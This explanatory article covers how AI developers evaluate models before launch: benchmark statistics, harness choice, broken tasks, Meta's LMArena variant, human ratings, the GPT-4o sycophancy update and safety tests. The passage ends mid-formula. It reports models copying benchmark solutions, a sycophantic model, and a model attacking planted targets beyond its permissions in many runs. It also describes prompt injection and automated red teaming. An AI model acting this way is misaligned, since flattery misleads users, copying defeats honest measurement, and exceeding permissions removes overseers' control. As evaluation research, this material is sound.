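A benchmark run starts with a set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes one of the hardest sets in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The set contains 338 mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI has published 12 of them and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot easily train on them.

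A program called the harness then feeds each task to the model, runs the tools the model calls and enforces the limits. On FrontierMath, the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. The harness forces the model to submit an answer after 660,000 tokens and ends the conversation at 1,000,000.

The team also has to choose how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six. If a problem counts as solved when either attempt succeeds, the score rises to eight (17%). A company could gain a few points over a rival just by allowing its own model more attempts.

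Scoring is simple when each task has one right answer. In coding, the harness usually runs software tests on the model's work. Afterwards, someone should check whether the model already knew the answers or found them somewhere. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of those 48 problems, so results on the other 20 are a useful check. Sometimes people have to read what the model did to find out whether it copied an answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

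Finally, the developer compares the result with those of its previous model and rival models. It can run the rival models itself under the same conditions, or copy the scores their developers published, which is faster but mixes results from different harnesses and limits.

### How large a lead has to be

A score is an estimate, because a different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different one. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

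$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 80% on 200 questions:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5.5 points, so it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%.

Suppose a rival scores 84%. If the two models answered separate sets of 200 questions, the margin of error on the 4-point lead would be about 7.5 points. If they answered the same questions, the margin is usually smaller and depends on how often only one of them was right:

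$$SE_{\text{lead}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of questions that only the rival answered correctly, and $c$ is the number that only the candidate did. With $b = 14$ and $c = 6$, the margin is 4.3 points, so the lead could still be due to chance. Many leads that companies announce on launch day are no larger than this. Calculating the narrower margin also requires the rival's answer to every question, which a developer usually doesn't have if it copied a published score.

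Small sets of very hard problems are noisier still. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

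The formula misleadingly gives a standard error of zero for a score of 0%. A model with a 4.3% chance of solving each problem would still solve none of the 68 about one time in twenty. The benchmark run alone is therefore weak evidence that Astra was better than the others. On repeated attempts, Astra resolved one of its two conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so these solutions were not luck. But Adamczewski and Bloom reported repeated attempts only for Astra.

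Readers also need to check what published error bars mean. Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows one standard error either way, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

### Time and cost

If task $i$ takes time $t_i$ and $m$ tasks can run at once, the whole run takes at least

$$T \ge \max\left(t_{\max},\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_i t_i\right)$$

For short questions, the second term usually determines the running time. A thousand questions of 3 minutes each take 50 hours one after another but only half an hour if 100 run at once. For long agent tasks, the first term soon becomes the larger one. The Erdős benchmark allows 72 hours of working time per conjecture, so a run can take three days even with all 68 attempts in parallel. Extra processors would not shorten it unless they made the model answer faster. If the team then finds a mistake in its setup, a repeat can take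 another three days, which would not fit in a 4-day schedule.

A lower time limit would save days but change the result. Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours, so with a 12-hour limit it would have scored 0% like the other models. In other attempts it resolved the same conjectures in as little as 5 and 8 hours, so its score under a tight limit would depend heavily on luck.

The paper puts the cost of Astra's run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at the limit of $300 each. The actual bill was probably higher, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572, which implies a total of about $37,000 at list prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a third solution that had cost $405. They could not correct how the model paced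 its work, because its budget tool had shown the wrong amount remaining. Their extra attempts brought the total above $220,000.

Comparing models multiplies the cost, since running four rivals on the same 68 conjectures would cost up to $81,600 at the intended limit. A developer pays less than list price to run its own model, though it still has to find the processors, and it pays whatever its rivals charge to run their models. These sums are small next to the cost of training a frontier model, so money is a weak reason to skip a benchmark.

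### The choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

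| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

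The harness mattered far more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in Adapter, OpenAI's preferred harness, than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Adapter runs were also about 3.66 times as fast. In the Standard harness, Astra scored half as high at low effort as it did with no effort, so a team with time to test only one setting could have published a badly misleading score. The 12 runs cost about $359,000 in total.

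Both of Astra's best scores are useful. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same simple interface. Customers using OpenAI's own tools may learn more from the 99.9% score. The higher score is also a better guide to the most the model can do, which matters in tests of dangerous capabilities.

The confusion started when people compared scores across harnesses. OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared that score for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still led by about 55 points on that harness, but the popular comparison overstated its lead by 37 points. The Next Web acknowledged that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

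A developer can choose a harness in minutes but needs extra runs to measure how much the choice affects the scores. If short of time, the developer will naturally tune the harness for its own model and copy its rivals' scores, which biases the comparison in its favor.

### Faulty questions

Even a careful run gives a poor measurement if the tasks are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

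An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions. Others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. Some tasks had vague or misleading instructions.

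The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Models may have gained those points through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code. A lead of a few points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model writes better software.

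FrontierMath had a similar problem, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its questions. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, Epoch AI released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of posts on the subject, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. If so, the errors had distorted estimates of the models' ability more than comparisons between them.

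A check on this scale doesn't fit into a 4-day benchmark run. But the questions exist before the candidate does, so a developer can audit them months earlier without delaying the launch. During the run, the developer can save time by using fewer benchmarks and reading a sample of the failures in each.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Sometimes the problem is which model was tested. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models. One, Maverick, quickly took second place on the site with a score of 1417, which Meta highlighted in its press release.

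Meta's Maverick ranked second on LMArena with a version that Meta had not released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's fine print described this version as an experimental chat model "optimized for conversationality". LMArena's rules had not explicitly forbidden submitting such a version, but LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It then changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

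A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumor that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said users saw uneven quality because the software still needed to be stabilized.

Later statements were less favorable to Meta. Fortune (2026) writes that the company admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But LeCun had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the original Llama. These statements don't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can tune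 a special version for a benchmark without training on its questions.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the launch. LMArena let some developers do this and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Each measured score includes some luck, so the best of several is too high on average:

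$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$ and $N$ the number of variants, all drawn from the same distribution. To show the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

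The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points, or a standard deviation of nearly 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points too high by luck alone. That might raise a model several places, but probably not thirty. Most of Maverick's drop more likely came from real differences between the two versions, particularly the chat tuning.

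The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site. LMArena (now called Arena) disputed several claims and argued that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also said that its rules would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants. New votes correct for luck, but if the old votes still count, about half of the bias remains after 2,000 old and 2,000 new votes. New votes do not correct for tuning that makes answers more appealing to voters but no better. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limited the ranking to generally available models, which addresses the Maverick problem.

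It is unclear whether a deadline played any part. The Verge cites a report that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of internal expectations, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the model came out when it was ready. Meta tested 27 variants, which does not suggest that it cut testing short. But the last comparison would have been quick, since Meta only had to test the version it was about to release and publish that score.

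### What scoring after launch can repair

Independent scoring makes up fairly well for a hurried comparison with rival models. Outside groups can test every model in the same way and have less reason to favor one. LMArena had a score for the released version of Maverick within about a week, and ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day. A company that leaves most comparisons to these groups still learns nearly as much, though it loses some publicity.

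However, outsiders often use the same faulty questions. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard and tested all models with a uniform setup. This removes the advantage of a special harness but leaves the broken tasks. Outsiders may also lack proper access at launch. For GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI at first had to enter the problems in the web app and grade the answers by hand.

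Old benchmarks also lose value as solutions spread. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI can exclude solved problems when it tests models trained on later data, but with only 51 problems left, the margin of error in a comparison is about 15% wider at the same score.

Scoring a model after release helps least with the launch decision. OpenAI uses capability results in its deployment and safety decisions, so an error that outsiders find a week later may already have affected one. The developer of a model like Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, cannot take back the copies. Even in a hurry, a developer should therefore test the exact version it will release against its predecessor, using the same questions and harness, and leave the wider ranking to others.

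## Human evaluation: comparisons, expert trials and small user tests

Many requests to an assistant have no single right answer that a program can check. A benchmark score won't show whether an explanation is clear, or whether a reply to someone in distress is kind without being dishonest. A developer needs people to judge these qualities, and can collect their judgments through blind comparisons, long trials by its own experts, and A/B tests on customers.

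### Blind side-by-side ratings

In a blind comparison, as on Arena, a rater picks the better of two answers from unnamed models or calls a tie. The raters can be members of the public or people the developer pays, such as doctors for medical questions. The team records little more than the rater's choice in each comparison, so it needs many comparisons.

How many depends on how close the two models are. Equal models would each win a share $p$ of 50%. If $d$ is the smallest lead over that share worth detecting, the team needs about this many votes:

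$$n \approx \frac{8\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 8 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 = 7.84$, rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equal models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. A candidate that wins 60% of votes needs about 200 votes to show its lead, and one that wins 52% needs about 5,000. On Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes, so confirming it takes almost 10,000 votes.

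Collecting the votes for an Arena ranking takes days. Extra raters shorten the wait, because one vote doesn't depend on another.

Raters also disagree with each other. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support by chatbots, uses as its benchmark an earlier finding that two people chose the same answer about 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and 63% of the time when ties counted. Even an excellent judge will therefore often disagree with an individual rater. Raters can also still see a model's style when its name is hidden. Long, heavily formatted answers probably helped Meta's experimental Llama 4 model win votes, and flattery can do the same.

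### Extended trials by expert staff

At OpenAI, the people who do the "vibe checks" are experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec, its document on how models should behave. They report impressions and examples, which are harder to compare than scores.

The time this takes depends on how rare a fault is. If it appears in a share $q$ of conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ conversations is

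$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A fault that occurs in 10% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 conversations. If it occurs in 1%, testers need about 300 conversations for the same chance, which ten people could complete in a few days. But testers also have to recognize the fault, and adding more of them doesn't shorten the wait for one that appears only after several hours of conversation.

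Experts can notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure, which makes their trials hard to replace. The drawback is that they may only be able to report that something feels wrong, and a manager with a launch date can easily discount that. (Trials of whether a model helps people carry out biological or cyber attacks also use human participants, but they belong with the safety tests.)

### A/B tests and the number of users

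In an A/B test, customers judge the model, mostly just by using the product. Besides ratings and preferences, OpenAI tracks how many people return daily or weekly. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that this return rate had become an important measure by April 2025.

The team now has to estimate two shares, one for each model, instead of comparing one share with a fixed 50%. Chance affects both estimates, so the number doubles, and each group, or arm, needs that many users:

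$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Telling 50% from 51% therefore takes

$$\frac{16 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 40{,}000 \text{ users per arm}$$

| Difference to detect | Users per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% or 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% or 52% | 10,000 |
| 50% or 51% | 40,000 |
| 0.15% or 0.20% | about 96,000 |
| 0.15% or 0.165% | about 1.07 million |

If 20,000 people a day enter each arm, the test of 50% against 52% has enough users after half a day, and the test of 50% against 51% has enough after two days. A company with more users can reach those numbers sooner, but it has good reason to run any A/B test for a full week, because people may use an assistant differently at weekends.

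The last two rows of the table are about rare harms. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. A 10% increase in that number would affect another 120,000 people, but detecting it reliably would take more than a million users per arm, or 53 days at 20,000 a day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that undesired replies in sensitive conversations are so rare, and the company's A/B tests so small, that the results have wide error bars.

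### Effects that build over weeks

Adding users shortens a test of first impressions, but not a test of something that takes a month to develop. A two-day test would miss emotional reliance that begins in the third week, even with a million users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is one of the larger studies of such effects. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

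People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their state at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so loneliness may have been part of the reason for heavy use.

The comparison between voice and text is more useful for planning a launch test. At equal levels of daily use, people with the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Among heavy users this advantage faded, and those with the neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than those who typed. A company that compared only the averages could have chosen the version that was worse for its heaviest users.

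People's initial liking for a chatbot can also fade. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier studies lasting 3 to 12 weeks. In one, people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, and their attraction to it and willingness to confide in it fell.

A high return rate may even be a sign that a model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users more than it should. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right, less willing to apologize, and more likely to say they would use the model again. The researchers proposed auditing models for sycophancy before release.

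A developer that can't wait a month could keep a small group of users on the old model after launch and compare the groups later. This doesn't delay the release, but if the new model does harm, most users will have had it for a month before anyone can measure the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used all these kinds of evidence except a long-term study before it launched its flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers had made many versions with slightly different training recipes, and they ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

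HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable.

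The offline tests looked good too, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on its own.

The only warning came from the expert testers. OpenAI wrote that some had found the model's behavior slightly "off" and were concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported stronger concerns. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the experts' doubts when it made its decision.

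OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Users quickly complained, and one got an encouraging answer about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version.

That version, known as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback removed the worst of the behavior, but hundreds of millions of people still had a somewhat sycophantic model.

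Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That is fair, though a longer A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Another week of the same ratings would probably have produced the same winner, because the test measured users' approval and users tend to approve of flattery. Users exposed the fault through complaints in their own words, which a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings leaves out.

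Spending a few days checking the experts' doubts would have been more useful. Once someone suspects flattery, a team can write several hundred prompts containing bad ideas or false claims, run them on the old and new models, and count how often each model agrees. But OpenAI had no rule that let an expert's objection delay the launch until someone had checked it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

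OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would comment directly on a model before launch.

OpenAI has kept part of this. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a behavior problem can now stop a launch.

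The record is weaker for ordinary conversation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, both versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. In A/B tests, one version also seemed slightly worse, though with low statistical confidence, and the other was clearly better. OpenAI published these results and said it was still investigating.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that did worse than the previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the violation rate tripled. The company called the drop statistically significant but launched anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during tests with real users. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of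 test gave different results.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. It built the simulations to be much harder than normal use, and the new model still did better than the default model of three months earlier, which had scored 85.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had made a similar argument, in a case where the decline on emotional reliance was not statistically significant. But OpenAI published no figures for the August test with users, so readers can't tell how large an increase it could have detected. For rare harms, a small test that finds no increase is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI had again given results from live users more weight than a warning from another kind of test, although this time the warning was a published number.

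Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the August 2026 card has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders can't check that promise from these documents.

Commercial pressure had also returned by then. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives extra weight to the measure on which HH had done so well.

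### Model judges in place of people

A language model can read two answers and pick the better one in seconds, so it is an obvious substitute for human raters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong model judges agreed with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement has been lower on other tasks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of 100 samples.

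Part of any such figure is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5-Thinking's 75.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.44.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five model judges 4,000 Arena comparisons on which people had already voted. The judges' agreement with the voters was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, partly because the researchers left out comparisons that voters had called a tie but allowed the judges to declare ties.

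Developers usually care more about which model wins overall than about single verdicts, and the choice of judge affected the overall winner a great deal in this test. The researchers directly compared 33 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, and voters had a clear favorite in 23 of those 33.

| Judge | Pairs ranked in a different order from voters, of 36 | Clear results that matched voters |
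|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The larger Claude models matched voters less well than the small one, so a developer can't assume that the most capable judge will best predict what people will like. This doesn't make the larger models' verdicts worse, since voters can be wrong.

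The best judges, Flash-Lite and Haiku, each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' favorite on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight of them took 50 or more human votes. For Sonnet, Opus and Luna, even the largest samples failed on 26% to 70% of pairs. Han and Kim attribute this to bias, which more verdicts from the same judge do not remove. Adding a second judge helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, and it gave a result for just 8 of the 23 pairs. With nine models and five judges, the study is too small to rank judges in general, but it shows that a developer has to check its own judge against human votes.

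Model judges also favor their own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. A developer that uses its current model to judge the next one may therefore get too high a score for the new model, particularly if the two write alike.

Arena's own substitute avoids some of these problems. Arena trained a reward model, which scores answers, on millions of visitors' votes and uses it to rank a new model in under an hour. For models released after the training data ended in April 2026, this ranking correlated above 0.98 with the later ranking from live votes. In head-to-head comparisons, it picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the real gap exceeded 10 points. Arena labels these scores as automatic and updates them once enough people have voted. Arena has to keep retraining the reward model because people's preferences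 change.

These are Arena's figures for its own product, but the time saving is plausible. However, a judge trained to predict votes will also learn to overrate whatever voters overrate, so it would probably have approved HH too, in less time.

Model judges are safer to use for narrower questions. OpenAI uses them to check whether a reply breaks a written rule on emotional dependence, which is easier to verify than whether people will enjoy the reply. In its newer tests, a model also plays the user, so a long conversation takes far less time than one with a person. These tests can show that the assistant encourages dependence, but they can't measure how a month of such conversations affects someone.

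Model judges can sensibly sort thousands of answers while people read the cases where judges disagree, a random sample of the rest, and anything the experts have flagged. With a few hundred human votes collected beforehand, the company could identify a judge as poor as Luna. Replacing people altogether often saves less time than it seems. In the invented schedule, removing human evaluation would bring the release forward only if the company had also cut the internal and outside safety tests to less than 10 days each.

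## Safety tests by the developer

The invented schedule lists the developer's own safety tests as a single 15-day block, but in practice some finish in an afternoon and others take longer than most launches. A company that has to save a week can keep only the fast tests, but they don't measure the same things as the slow ones.

### The kinds of test and how long they take

The durations below are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish them.

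| Kind of test | What the developer learns | Duration | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Whether the model knows dangerous things and refuses harmful requests | Hours | Computing power |
| Agent tasks with elicitation | How far the model can get on long tasks, such as a cyberattack on a test network | Days to weeks | Length of the tasks, and staff to improve the setup |
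| Expert red teaming | Whether skilled attackers can get harmful help | Days to weeks | Experts' time |
| Alignment tests | Whether the model deceives people or acts beyond its instructions | Days, plus the time to build new tests | Staff to design scenarios and read transcripts |
| Trials with novices | Whether the model helps people do something dangerous | Months | How fast people learn and work |

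Question sets are quick to run but can be hard to interpret. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a warning level of 80% based on experts' answers. Astra got 63% right, but safety training had made it refuse or only partly answer 16 of the 22 questions it missed. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%. A hurried team that looked only at the raw score would have concluded that the model was below the warning level.

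A developer can avoid this guesswork by using a "helpful only" version. Anthropic tested several of these alongside the normal versions while training Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score any of them reached.

Results on agent tasks depend heavily on elicitation. In one automated test of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) as with Anthropic's standard one. A team with less time will try fewer such improvements, so it will probably measure a lower ability, which makes the model look safer.

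Red teaming used to depend mostly on people, but developers now also train models to do it. OpenAI uses a family of attacker models called GPT-Red. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not score well only by recognizing that attacker's patterns. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that read each answer and adjusted their next attempt.

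The scores can look better than they are, because real attackers can try again. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would succeed at least once with probability

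$$1 - 0.9979^{1000} \approx 88\%$$

Alignment tests check whether a model causes harm that no user requested, the kind of problem that later led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and put a second copy of each answer in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

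OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident. After Astra finished training, it built two others, on how models react to blocked actions and warnings. New tests like these take staff time close to the launch, when the schedule is tightest. A company that reruns only its old tests saves that time but may miss a failure recently seen in a similar model.

### A trial too slow for a launch

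Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while 36 experts averaged 22%. Scores like these suggest that a model could coach a beginner through laboratory work, though the beginner would still have to know what to ask, notice mistakes and carry out the steps by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques,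 and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain a gap of that size. They also succeeded about six days sooner. For DNA cloning, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

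The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. Its 95% interval for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. By the rule for A/B tests, reliably distinguishing a 6.6% success rate from one twice as high would take about 330 people per group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

The sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the month the paper came out. A developer running its own trial could skip the months of analysis and writing for publication, but it would still need to recruit people and give them weeks in a laboratory. More computing power would not shorten the time the cells take to grow.

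A company therefore cannot repeat such a trial for every candidate. It can run one on a current model, without delaying a release, to learn how well its fast tests predict what people can do. A trial of mid-2025 models also gives only weak reassurance about models released in late 2026, particularly because the participants' main difficulties included wrong answers to questions that newer models may answer correctly.

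A trial on paper takes less time than a laboratory trial because participants only write a plan, which experts then grade. In such a trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and its mistakes led to plans that would not have worked. Anthropic used this as evidence that the model was below its next danger threshold, though it called the conclusion less clear than it would like. A trial on paper also doesn't test the manual skill that the laboratory trial measured.

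### What a clean result still allows

OpenAI warned in Astra's system card that the absence of attacks on the planted targets did not show that the model would respect every limit in real use. The test covered only two such services, and a test that finds no failures cannot rule out a low failure rate.

Suppose a model fails in a share $q$ of uses. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

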